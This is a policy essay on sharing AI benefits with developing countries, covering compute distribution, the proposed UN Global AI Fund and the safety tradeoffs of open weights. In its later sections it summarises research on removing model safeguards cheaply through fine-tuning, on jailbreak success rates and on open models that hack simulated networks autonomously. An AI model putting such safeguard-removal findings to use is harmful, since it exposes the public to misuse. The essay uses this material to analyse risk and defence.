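Companies that sell services abroad also need current models. India and the Philippines have created many jobs in call centres, data processing and back-office work. Suppose a firm in Manila processes insurance claims for an American client. If the client can buy a model that handles most claims without help, the firm has to offer something better, and last year's model won't be enough. The Bank cites one large freelance platform on which jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. Other studies found no measurable effect on outsourcing, or expect AI to increase it by making workers more productive. Even so, the danger to such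 firms is serious, because their rivals in rich countries often get new models first.

### What the market can take back

A company that cuts prices to win customers can raise them later. In November 2025 OpenAI began giving new Indian users of ChatGPT Go a free year, which is generous but also a common way to build a customer base. A company that provides the chips, cloud service and model together can also make it expensive to leave. The earlier worry about dependence on foreign systems therefore applies to commercial supply as well as to aid.

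Open-weight models offer some protection, since nobody can withdraw them, but companies may stop releasing new ones. The World Bank reports that the open share of newly released "notable" models fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025. It explains that firms tend to open a technology when they expect to earn more in related markets than they lose in the one they open. Meta, which had released several strong open models, launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the performance gap between open-weight and closed models reopened in 2025 after briefly closing the year before.

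Losing access to open models would matter less if closed models also keep getting cheaper. Tabarrok notes that newer frontier models cost less to run at any given level of performance, so a health ministry that lost its supply of open models could probably still afford a closed one. But it would again depend on a supplier that could change the price or end the service.

### Is benefit-sharing unnecessary?

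The market already gives someone in Jakarta with a smartphone and a good connection most of what they would get from a benefit-sharing programme that offered a basic chatbot. The argument that benefit-sharing is unnecessary is much weaker for a village without electricity, where no company expects to make a profit, and for banks and service firms that need current models.

The World Bank itself still wants governments to widen access to computing power, and it suggests that smaller economies finance regional data centres together. It is also working with partners on Mission 300, a programme to bring electricity to 300 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa by 2030. If rich countries pay for part of such a programme, they are sharing wealth that helps people use AI, even if they provide no chips or models.

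Grigorian's point about debt also supports outside help of this kind. A government that cannot afford a data centre may struggle to pay for rural power lines too, so it may need funding to build the foundations first.

Spending on basic infrastructure would make recipients more independent than an AI subscription would, because a power line works with any supplier's AI and keeps working if the donor loses interest. That independence makes it a poor fit for the safety bargain, because O'Keefe wants benefits that a state can use only while it honours the agreement, and power lines and literacy are hard to take back.

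## Whether computing power is what developing countries lack

The World Bank's chief economist says developing economies can benefit from AI without big data centres. The Group of 77 wants its members to develop and adapt AI themselves, which requires chips. Which advice a government should follow depends on how little computing power its country has, what the country would do with more, and whether it could rent that power from abroad.

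### Where the chips are

Companies treat the number and location of their chips as trade secrets, so researchers have to count what they can see from outside. Vili Lehdonvirta and two colleagues at Oxford counted public cloud regions, places where a cloud company runs data centres for paying customers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports their results from 2024. Only 39 countries had a cloud region, and 30 of those had regions with graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip. The United States and China had 49 of the regions with GPUs, and the other 28 countries had 52.

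The Oxford team calls countries with chips for training the "Compute North", those with chips for inference the "Compute South", and everywhere else a "Compute Desert". The team counts a region with 500 chips the same as one with 50,000, and leaves out chips that companies and governments keep for their own use.

Epoch AI comes closer to measuring quantities by listing large GPU clusters and adding up their performance. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of that total and China had 15%. That left about 10% for everyone else, including rich countries such as Germany, Japan and France. The list has more than 500 clusters but covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's cluster performance. Epoch AI still considers the shares broadly representative. The shares are least informative about countries with only a few hundred chips in a university, since the list tracks large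 facilities. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also includes a database built from customs and production records, which doesn't depend on anyone announcing a cluster.

The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, uses broader measures. One is the capacity of "co-location" data centres, which rent space to many companies. Another is the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest listed supercomputers. The table gives shares of the world total, and the computing figures are from June 2025.

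| | China | All other developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 17% | 65% |
| Economic output | 17% | 19% |
| Co-location data-centre capacity | 7% | 16% |
| Top-500 supercomputing capacity | 2% | 1% |

Developing countries other than China have almost as large a share of the world's ordinary data-centre space as of its economy, so their shortage of space is mostly a result of being poor. But their share of the most powerful supercomputers is far smaller than their income would predict. The gap is widest in Sub-Saharan Africa, which has 16% of the world's people, 1% of its co-location data-centre capacity and none of the 500 most powerful supercomputers. Neither measure counts AI chips directly, and the Bank thinks the supercomputer figure for China is probably too low.

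These figures show where the machines are, but a start-up in Lagos can rent chips in Ireland. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's cluster data, notes that many of the systems it lists are available remotely. Trade figures give some idea of which countries rent computing power abroad. In 2023 high-income countries bought about 84% of American cloud exports, upper-middle-income countries 14%, lower-middle-income countries 2%, and low-income countries a share that rounded to zero. The recorded total of $8.3 billion equals only 4% of the three biggest cloud companies' revenue, so official statistics miss a lot of this trade. Still, they give no sign that the poorest countries are renting abroad the computing power they lack at home.

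Ownership of AI chips is even more concentrated than their location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A chip in Malaysia may therefore belong to an American company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also notes that most frontier developers train and run their models on chips they don't own, so ownership doesn't show who uses the chips.

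### Four uses for compute

Training a frontier model needs the most compute. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on the limits of national AI capability, puts the cost of a 2026 training programme in the hundreds of millions of dollars and cites projections of $1–3 billion per model for late 2027. A typical cluster for this work has 100,000 chips, costs $3–5 billion to build and draws 130–180 megawatts. No aid programme under discussion would pay for one in each region.

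Falling training costs help latecomers somewhat. The paper estimates that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost single-digit millions in 2026, and it concludes that a determined state "can always build last year's model". But a state can often download a model of about that age for free, so it would need another reason to train one, such as a language that existing models handle badly.

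Adapting an existing model is much cheaper than training a new one. The World Bank gives Amazon's price for renting a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips as $98 an hour. If a team could adapt a small open-weight model to a local language in a week on one such machine, it would cost about $16,000, which a ministry could afford but a student could not.

Research takes a lot of computing time because a group has to run many experiments, most of which fail. Renting one of Amazon's machines continuously for a year would cost about $860,000. Few university departments in poor countries can afford that, and researchers who want to study how models learn can't do so with a free chatbot.

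Running a model for a whole population costs more in total, but the country doesn't have to own any chips. At GPT-5.6 Luna's price of about 0.04 cents a question, ten million people asking 20 questions a day would cost about $29 million a year. A government might still want the chips nearby. GZERO Media (2026) says data centres for inference need to be close to users because even small delays matter, while companies can put training centres wherever they find enough power, land and internet capacity. A health ministry may also want patient records to stay under domestic law.

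Extra chips would help most with adapting models and doing research, where a few hundred could support most of what a small country's universities want to do. For running models at scale, money to pay for AI services would often work as well as chips, unless the government's main concern is control.

### Selling compute abroad

Some developing countries hope to supply compute as well as use it. A country with cheap hydropower or gas could run data centres and sell the computing to foreigners, which would earn more than selling the energy. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, tests this idea with a trade model of 85 countries.

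The model starts with the cost of producing an hour of compute in each country, which depends on electricity, hardware and the data centre itself. Lokshin corrects for energy subsidies, which make power look cheaper than it is. The model then adds a cost for distance from the buyer, which applies to inference, because answers arrive later, but not to training. Lokshin also adds a "sovereignty premium", an extra cost for a buyer's distrust of the country where the computing happens. The model limits capacity so that a small country cannot supply the whole world.

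The cost of producing compute differs by only 12–20% between countries, because hardware accounts for roughly 90% of it and everyone buys hardware at world prices. Suppose an hour of compute costs $1, and hardware makes up 90 cents of that. A country that halved all its other costs would save 5 cents. A foreign bank worried about sanctions or a sudden change in data law could easily decide that the saving isn't worth the risk.

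When Lokshin includes the premium for distrust, developing countries lose nearly all their potential exports to rich OECD countries. Borrowing costs have a similar effect. If a local operator pays ten percentage points more for capital than a big American cloud company, its costs rise by about 29 cents per GPU-hour, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers. Lokshin concludes that the main constraint is credibility, which includes enforceable data rules, stable regulation, reliable power contracts and good relations with the buyers' governments.

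Investment so far fits this. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, but it has five megawatts of data-centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in the industry. Malaysia, India and Brazil, which have attracted the most among developing countries, are in the middle of the cost ranking. *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure* (Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, 2026), another World Bank paper, also finds that institutions, policy and risk help determine which countries specialise in cloud services.

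The conclusion about trust depends on the premium for distrust, which is hard to estimate. In the model, even a small premium would eliminate the exports, because the cost differences are so narrow. Some other inputs are also rough. *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) lists estimates of data-centre capacity that Lokshin compiled from industry sources, and an index of grid reliability that combines governance scores with Lokshin's own rating of each country's grid. Weak institutions therefore lower a country's reliability score, so the model may exaggerate how much institutions matter.

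At least one small country, Armenia, is trying anyway, deploying 50,000 GPUs as part of a $4 billion investment. If foreign customers take up that capacity, Lokshin will look too pessimistic about trust, at least for countries on good terms with the United States.

The results are more encouraging for countries that want compute for their own use. Any such country can produce it for not much more than the cheapest country can, provided it can borrow on similar terms. A development bank could remove much of the extra cost by lending at a lower rate, without supplying any chips.

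### Ways of supplying it

The most direct method is for a government to subsidise compute for its own researchers and companies. The Indian government said in late 2025 that its national AI programme had more than 38,000 GPUs available from private providers, at about 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour. South Korea gives start-ups vouchers of up to $33,000 for local cloud services, and several Chinese cities have promised vouchers worth $140,000 to $280,000.

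The price matters as much as the size of the voucher. At Amazon's price, $33,000 would pay for one eight-chip machine for two weeks, compared with more than seven months at India's price. But somebody has to pay the difference, and the World Bank warns that these programmes are expensive to expand and keep going. Strict entry rules can also direct the help to prestigious universities and established start-ups that already have some compute. A subsidy doesn't increase the number of chips, so if supply is short it mostly changes who gets them.

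Private companies can build regional centres instead. In 2025 Cassava Technologies, an African telecoms and data-centre company, announced that it would install Nvidia chips in South Africa and then in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Investors bear the risk under this approach, but they need customers who can pay. The World Bank lists small markets, low purchasing power and unreliable electricity among the reasons companies hesitate to build in poorer countries.

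At the cost per chip in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a data centre for the middle-income country that wanted 20,000 chips would cost between $600 million and $1 billion. Renting the same number of chips continuously for four years, at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, would cost about $1.75 billion. But a renter pays only for the hours it uses, so an owner whose chips last four years would have to keep them busy between about a third and 57% of the time to match the cost of renting, before paying for electricity and staff. Falling rental prices would raise that figure. The American export rules of November 2026 give countries such as Brazil another reason to rent.

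Several small countries could keep a shared computing centre busier than any of them could alone. At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Members of a pool would have to agree on who pays, who goes first when the machines are full, and whose law covers the data.

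"Data embassies" could partly solve the legal problem. In 2017 Estonia backed up government data in a centre in Luxembourg, which agreed to give the facility the same rights as a conventional embassy. Monaco did something similar in 2021, and Australia has considered hosting data for small Pacific states. These arrangements protect stored records. A shared GPU pool would be harder to run this way because users from many countries would take turns on the same chips, but members could at least agree that the host may not inspect or seize their data.

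Cloud credits are the easiest form of help to hand out, because a company can give a university or start-up an allowance on its existing machines without building anything. The World Bank finds that recipients in developing countries often leave these credits unused, because too few people there know how to set up and manage AI work in the cloud. An unused credit costs the company little, so its announced value can be much larger than its benefit. The value of India's 38,000 chips likewise depends on how many hours people use them and for what.

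### The Global Fund for AI

The largest proposal for a pooled fund comes from the United Nations. In September 2024, its advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". The Secretary-General's report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), explains how the fund might work. It sorts countries into five tiers of "AI maturity", because a country without reliable electricity and one with thriving start-ups need different kinds of funding.

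| Tier | Typical situation | Likely source of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Weak power and internet, few experts, usually no national AI strategy | Aid, philanthropy and the country's own budget |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic compute in universities or government, with early pilots in health, education and farming | Mostly the same |
| 2, "AI ready" | National data centres or mid-sized clusters, and the first AI start-ups | Development loans, mixed with grants and private investment |
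| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use of AI, stable power and national computing platforms | The same, with more private money |
| 4, "AI developers" | Companies that train large models, with substantial domestic compute | Mostly private shares and debt |

The fund would mainly support countries in the bottom tier, with some help for those in the tier above. It would pay for what the report calls a "minimum irreducible" capacity in skills, compute, data and models, along with a national strategy and links to other countries' work. The lack of a national strategy is an obstacle, and 84% of the least developed countries had none in 2024. An initial $1–3 billion would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years. The fund would close once it had met its goals.

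The fund would rely on voluntary contributions, mostly from governments and philanthropies. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipient representatives and others would guide its operations, and independent panels would assess proposals. Some payments could depend on results, as they do at the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002.

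The report also suggests less conventional sources of money. Donors could sign legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years and sell bonds against them, as they have done for Gavi's vaccines, so that the fund could spend the money early. Creditors could cancel a country's debt if the country spent an equivalent amount on AI. Technology companies could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions.

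The report's precedent for that idea isn't very encouraging. An airline ticket charge for Unitaid, a global health agency, has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006. The report calls this a success, but the total after nearly 20 years is still below the AI fund's upper target.

In February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the global AI fund, an amount he described as less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). In July he told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, and that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a separate UN network to share expertise (The Eastleigh Voice, *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*). The network has moved faster, perhaps because a government can nominate an existing university without paying into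 a common fund.

Public pledges to the fund itself are hard to find. The UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, lists one milestone, the submission of the 2025 report, marked as completed. The Bridgetown summit in November called for more investment in AI capacity but, in Xinhua's account, announced no money for the fund. Guterres, the fund's main advocate, leaves office at the end of December 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The UN office in charge of this work also depends heavily on voluntary contributions, according to the Global Solutions Initiative, so it would have to raise money for both the fund and its own work.

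### What $3 billion would buy

If donors gave the full $3 billion and the fund spent all of it on compute, it could rent about 34,000 chips around the clock for four years at $2.50 per chip-hour, though the number depends heavily on the price. Each chip would run for about 35,000 hours and cost $87,600.

| Way of spending $3 billion | Chips |
|---|---|
| Rent for four years at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour | about 34,000 |
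| Rent for four years at the Amazon price the World Bank cites, about $12.25 | about 7,000 |
| Buy a data centre at $30,000–50,000 per chip | 60,000–100,000, before electricity and staff |

A fund this size would negotiate a discount, so Amazon's advertised price probably overstates what it would pay. Even in the best case, the fund would buy little computing power compared with what companies buy. Google has committed $15 billion to India alone, five times the fund's target, and OpenAI has proposed a $25 billion complex in Argentina. The biggest American AI companies expected to spend $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which equals the fund's $3 billion target every day and a half.

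France earlier suggested a "1%" levy on compute, which would be larger than the fund if paid in computing time. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports the world total in January 2026, and 1% of that would be the equivalent of at least 150,000 H100s, more than four times what the fund could rent at $2.50. The levy would also grow as companies installed more chips, without an annual appeal to donors. But five American companies own most of the chips, and a compulsory levy would need the consent of the US government, which rejects global governance of AI. A voluntary levy would be like the existing cloud credits on a larger scale, and those credits already go unused.

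The UN counts 92 countries as especially vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. If the 34,000 chips were shared equally, each country would get about 370. Training Llama 3 on that many would take more than 40 times as long as it took Meta with 16,000, but 370 chips could supply several university groups. The fund also has to pay for data and for training people, so it might be more realistic to spend a third of the money on compute. Each country would still get about 15 eight-chip machines, enough to adapt open models to local languages and let researchers run their own experiments, if the rest of the money has trained people to use them.

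## Whether wider access makes AI more dangerous

With enough computing power, a university group could adapt an open model to Hausa, but it could also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Security officials therefore tend to think that any wider access reduces safety. The size of the reduction depends on what the country receives, since a user can do far less with a chatbot account than with a downloaded model.

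### A ladder of access

Access takes at least seven forms, ranging from use of an ordinary chatbot to the knowledge of how to train a new model. Toward the latter end of this range, the recipient generally has more control and the provider has less. Adaptation, which developers call fine-tuning, means training a finished model further on new examples.

| Form of access | What the recipient gains | What the provider can still do | Main added danger |
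|---|---|---|---|
| Application, such as a chatbot | Answers and advice, without technical staff | See requests, block them, close the account | Individuals get past the safeguards |
| API | A service of its own, built on the model | The same, though it may not know the final users | Automated misuse on a larger scale |
| Adaptation through an API | A model better suited to local languages and tasks | Check the training examples, retest the model, delete it | New training weakens the safeguards |
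| Rented compute | Freedom to run or train any model it has | See who rents how much, and end the contract | Models without safeguards, out of their developers' sight |
| Owned chips | Computing that no foreign cloud company can cut off | Refuse further chips and parts | Secret training, or resale to somebody else |
| Downloadable weights | A permanent copy to run, study and alter | Nothing, once the copy exists | Anyone can remove the safeguards and pass the copy on |
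| Training know-how | The ability to make new models | Nothing | More developers who could make a dangerous model |

Even a chatbot carries some risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found in its second update that skilled attackers given ten attempts get past models' safeguards about half the time. But a chatbot's provider can notice an attack, close the attacker's account and strengthen the safeguard for all users.

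*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently gives up those options. But a recipient such as a health ministry gains privacy, because it can keep its patients' data on its own computers.

Most uses that help poor people directly need only the first three rungs. Pupils in Ghana learn mathematics from Rori by text message, and their schools don't need a copy of the model. A farm advice service or a clinic's assistant can work through an API, and a ministry may be able to improve a model's performance in a local language by fine-tuning it on the provider's computers.

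Countries need higher levels of access if they want to be independent of foreign suppliers. A finance minister who fears that a foreign government could shut down the tax office needs a model that nobody can withdraw and chips to run it on. The Group of 77 wants to shape the technology, which also requires knowing how to train models. Access therefore conflicts with safety mainly when countries seek independence. A country could get many of AI's benefits for health and education from a service that its supplier controls, without adding much to the danger. But such a service can disappear overnight, as two of Anthropic's models did in June 2026. Suppliers who want countries to keep relying on such a service for safety's sake would have to give them good reason to trust it.

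### How far open models trail the frontier

The danger of open weights depends on what the models can do. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the leading open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months across a broad set of tests.

AISI uses two kinds of test to track how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. One consists of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The other uses "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to break into by itself. One of these requires an attack of 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In July 2026 the best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models that were four months older on the short tasks and almost seven months older on the simulated network. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025.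 Barry reached a slightly higher figure for Epoch AI in October, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*.

By December, the comparison included much more powerful models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tests an open model from Moonshot AI in Beijing against the Anthropic model that the US government had restricted in June. Moonshot published the weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that on one simulated network Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. With so few attempts, that difference means little, and the two models also performed comparably on the other new simulated networks.

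Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. Neither model completed the hardest range, although two newer OpenAI models have. The networks had no human defenders, and AISI warns that the results don't necessarily show that either model could break into a well-defended network. The tests are therefore a poor guide to the danger for a large bank, though they may be a better guide for a district hospital with no security staff.

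Freely available models can become more dangerous even if they stay equally far behind the frontier. AISI found that the gap had broadly held since July while these models had become better at hacking, because the frontier had advanced. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027, according to Martin.

The open models also have weaker safeguards. Kimi did not refuse any of AISI's hacking tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking or biology tasks it received. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the weights. Kimi might have done even better with that data, but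 it at least matched Mythos 5 without it.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) review the wider evidence with more than 100 experts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the report describes underground markets that sell ready-made AI tools to attackers with little skill. The experts also consider open-weight models especially vulnerable to attempts to bypass their safeguards, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

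Evidence from outside the laboratory is newer and harder to interpret. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a run of critical software flaws disclosed in October 2026 as the point when AI's cyber risks "started to materialize". Security teams were under strain, which Lambert takes as a sign that the system for finding and repairing flaws was working. That month researchers also showed that an open model, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 each (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). Such attacks are more dangerous where people install updates late, as many offices with old computers and slow internet probably do.

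### How restriction could backfire

*The Open-Weight Paradox* accepts that open weights are risky but argues that restricting them can leave the world less safe. Its author, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, points out that a shortage of chips leaves most countries few ways to get a system they control except by downloading one. If governments blocked downloads without offering an alternative, people would still want AI and would use unapproved tools, depend more on foreign clouds or turn to suppliers outside Western rules. Auditors would then see less of what they did.

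The evidence for this shift is suggestive but thin. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, a third of the number Meta used to train Llama 3. The case shows that some buyers evade controls, but not that controls increase the total amount of hidden computing. The paper also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. Most of those tools were probably hosted chatbots, whose providers could still watch for misuse even if the employers could not.

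The paper also argues that restricting downloads does not address a weakness that open and closed models share. Researchers used fine-tuning to undo the safeguards of both Llama 2, an open model, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed one. For the closed model, this took as few as ten examples and cost less than 20 cents. Laws based on the amount of computing used in training do little to regulate such a small change. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

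This weakness is easier to manage in a closed model. OpenAI can inspect a customer's training examples, retest the altered model and delete it, but nobody can do that to a copy of Llama 2 on a private computer.

The argument is strongest where users have a close substitute. In the month that Washington barred foreigners from Mythos 5, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a weaker model that refused none of SaferAI's dangerous requests. Users who switched to GLM-5.2 left a provider that could block such requests. When a country restricts abilities that others already give away, the main effect is therefore that it can no longer monitor the users.

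Restricting access to an ability is more useful when no open model has it yet, because users have nothing to switch to. Restriction can then give defenders the four to seven months that AISI describes as preparation time. *The Open-Weight Paradox* accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but argues that this gain may disappear unless people have a supervised alternative.

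The paper proposes leaving model weights open and regulating the chips instead. New AI chips would keep signed records of large training runs, restrict the most capable models to approved machines and check in periodically with a licensing body. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some functions but keep running. Bodies such as the African Union and ASEAN would verify compliance in their own regions, and several parties would have to sign any order to slow a chip down or revoke its licence. This would partly address the worry that a foreign government could disable chips that a country's hospitals rely on.

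But chips already in use would stay outside the system for years. The scheme would also miss models small enough to run on a gaming computer. Those models follow the frontier so closely that the scheme would delay the spread of a given ability by about a year at most.

### Who got early access to Mythos

A delay helps only the defenders who can use the closed model in the meantime. In early April 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release and gave about 50 organisations access to look for flaws in their own software. The News' *IMF chief warns global monetary system not ready for AI cyber threats* reported that Anthropic was working with a group of major American firms, raising concerns that foreign companies would miss out on safety preparations.

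British banks got access at the end of April, according to Computer Weekly. Euro-area finance ministers also demanded access after discovering that no EU institution could see the model's findings (The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*).

The company later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Anthropic did not publish the list, but Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) repeats 14 country names from the *Financial Times*. All except India are high-income countries. At least two more countries remain unnamed. It is hard to find public reports of a bank, hospital or government agency in any other developing country getting access.

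Those countries still benefited indirectly. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and if a software company repairs one, a clinic in Lusaka that uses the software is safer once it installs the update. This is a good reason to start with companies whose software is widely used. Starting there does less to protect a payment system that a local firm wrote for one country's banks, because nobody with access has a reason to examine it.

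The International Monetary Fund warned that developing countries "may be disproportionately exposed" to attackers who look for weak defences, according to Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats*. Kristalina Georgieva, the Fund's head, said that advanced economies had to find a way to help the developing world defend itself, because the financial system is so interconnected that weak defences in one country put others at risk. She also told governments to budget for repairs, since "patching costs money".

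World Bank figures support the warning. Among the developing economies with the riskiest financial sectors, 77% have weak cybersecurity capacity, compared with 12% of high-income countries, according to a Ghanaian newspaper report, The New Statesman's *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026). The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between developing and high-income countries, because the first figure leaves out developing economies with safer financial sectors. Ogden (2026), in *(Don’t Let Them Be) Too Small To Save*, points out that financial inclusion has brought billions of people into the digital economy, and argues that AI-enabled attacks could undo decades of that progress.

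Seven months after the first partners started work, anyone could download Kimi, a model about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. A bank in Lagos can now use Kimi to search its own code without asking Anthropic or the US government, but attackers got the model on the same day. Earlier API access to Anthropic's model would have given the bank a head start while Anthropic kept the weights and monitored use. This wider access would have made the bank safer at little extra risk to anyone else.

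That risk would not have been zero. Anthropic requires new partners to meet its security standards, because a hacker who broke into a badly protected hospital's systems could use the hospital's account. The rule is sensible, but it tends to exclude the institutions that need the most help. A national or regional cybersecurity team could meet the standards and search for flaws for hospitals that cannot meet them.

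### Sharing the ability to test

Safety knowledge is easier to share than chips. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Published methods for testing models and public warnings about new kinds of attack fit this description well. Public goods are usually underfunded because each country can wait for another to pay. But a few rich states already pay for AI safety tests to protect themselves, and sharing the methods and results would often cost them little.

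The yearly review by Bengio and colleagues works this way. Governments at the Bletchley summit, including those of Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria, commissioned the series. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser, and anyone can read the result. But a health ministry cannot learn from a general review whether a particular chatbot gives safe advice in Swahili.

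Few developing countries have a public body that can assess whether wider access makes AI more dangerous. When the international network of AI safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, Kenya was the only developing country among its ten members. India announced its own institute two months later.

In 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise in which network members, including Kenya, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, among them Swahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts and found that safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. Automatic grading also varied in reliability, so speakers of the languages still had to check the answers, and Kenya and India can contribute such speakers more easily than Britain can.

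Open weights help an institute with little bargaining power. Kenya cannot make an American company hand over an unreleased model, but its researchers can download an open one and test it for as long as they like. The computing need not be expensive. AISI estimates that one long run on a simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. Specialists and realistic test networks are much harder to find. AISI could lend its networks to an institute in Nairobi, but the networks would have to stay confidential, because developers could train models on them and spoil the test.

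Incident reporting would need even less equipment. If a clinic in Accra found that an AI medical assistant recommends the wrong dose when a patient writes in Twi, a national office could warn the developer and clinics abroad that use the same model. The developer can correct an assistant that runs through an API for everyone at once, but clinics that run downloaded copies each have to hear about the problem and install the fix themselves. A country that chooses open weights for independence therefore needs such an office more.

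## Whether offers of benefits win cooperation on safety

A government might set up an office for AI incidents to protect its own patients. But tracking every advanced chip, or turning away a foreign developer who wants to train a model in secret, mostly protects people in other countries. The dual mandate assumes that governments will take these steps too if they get enough in return.

### What makes joining worthwhile

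A government has reason to join if the benefits, discounted by the chance that the supplier withholds them, are worth more than the cost of compliance plus whatever it could gain by staying outside. In symbols, it joins if

(1 − p) × B > C + G

where B is the yearly value of the benefits, p is the chance of not receiving them, C is the cost of compliance and G is the gain available outside. G might be a rival supplier's offer, or the freedom to train models without asking anyone. B includes only what the country could not get anyway, so a model that everybody can download adds nothing to it.

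The numbers in this table are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

| | Country with no frontier ambitions | Country with some |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits offered (B) | 100 | 300 |
| Chance they are withheld (p) | 20% | 20% |
| Expected benefits | 80 | 240 |
| Cost of compliance (C) | 15 | 60 |
| Gain available outside (G) | 40 | 400 |
| Decision | Joins, since 80 is more than 55 | Refuses, since 240 is less than 460 |

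The first country would stay out if it thought the chance of losing the benefits was above 45%. Its health minister might well raise that estimate after an episode like the American order of June 2026, which shut off two of Anthropic's models. The country would also stay out if better free models reduced the added value of the offer from $100 million to $65 million, because the expected benefits would then fall to $52 million.

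The second country would refuse even a perfectly reliable offer of $300 million. At the same 20% risk, the supplier would have to offer more than $575 million. This country might actually train a dangerous model, so its restraint is worth more to everyone else, but it also costs far more. An agency could sign up a hundred countries of the first kind without much changing who builds frontier AI. Their membership would still be useful, because developers would have fewer places to escape regulation.

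The formula simplifies by treating a government as a single decision-maker. The health ministry may receive most of the benefits, while the army cares most about what the country gives up.

### How sharing can draw in a competitor

When the benefit offered is technology, it can also change the danger itself. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rivals racing to deploy a risky technology. Each has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level by chance in each period. Each then decides whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to use. A more powerful version improves its user's chance of winning but increases the risk of a disaster for both rivals. At the top level of knowledge, deployment is safe.

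A disaster does each rival 1 unit of harm, winning does none, and losing does between 0 and 1, an amount the paper calls "enmity". Suppose the two are tied at the middle level. If both wait until one masters the technology, each has an even chance of losing, so the expected harm from waiting is half the enmity. Deploying a weaker version early is worthwhile if the chance of ending the race, multiplied by half the enmity, is greater than the chance of disaster. If early deployment has a 12% chance of ending the race and a 1% chance of disaster, it is worthwhile once enmity exceeds one-sixth.

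A rival one level behind the leader understands the same technology less well, so its risk of disaster is higher. In one of the paper's examples, that risk is 11%, and the rival holds back if enmity is moderate. If the leader shares enough knowledge to bring the rival level, the risk falls to 1%, early deployment becomes attractive, and the rival joins the race.

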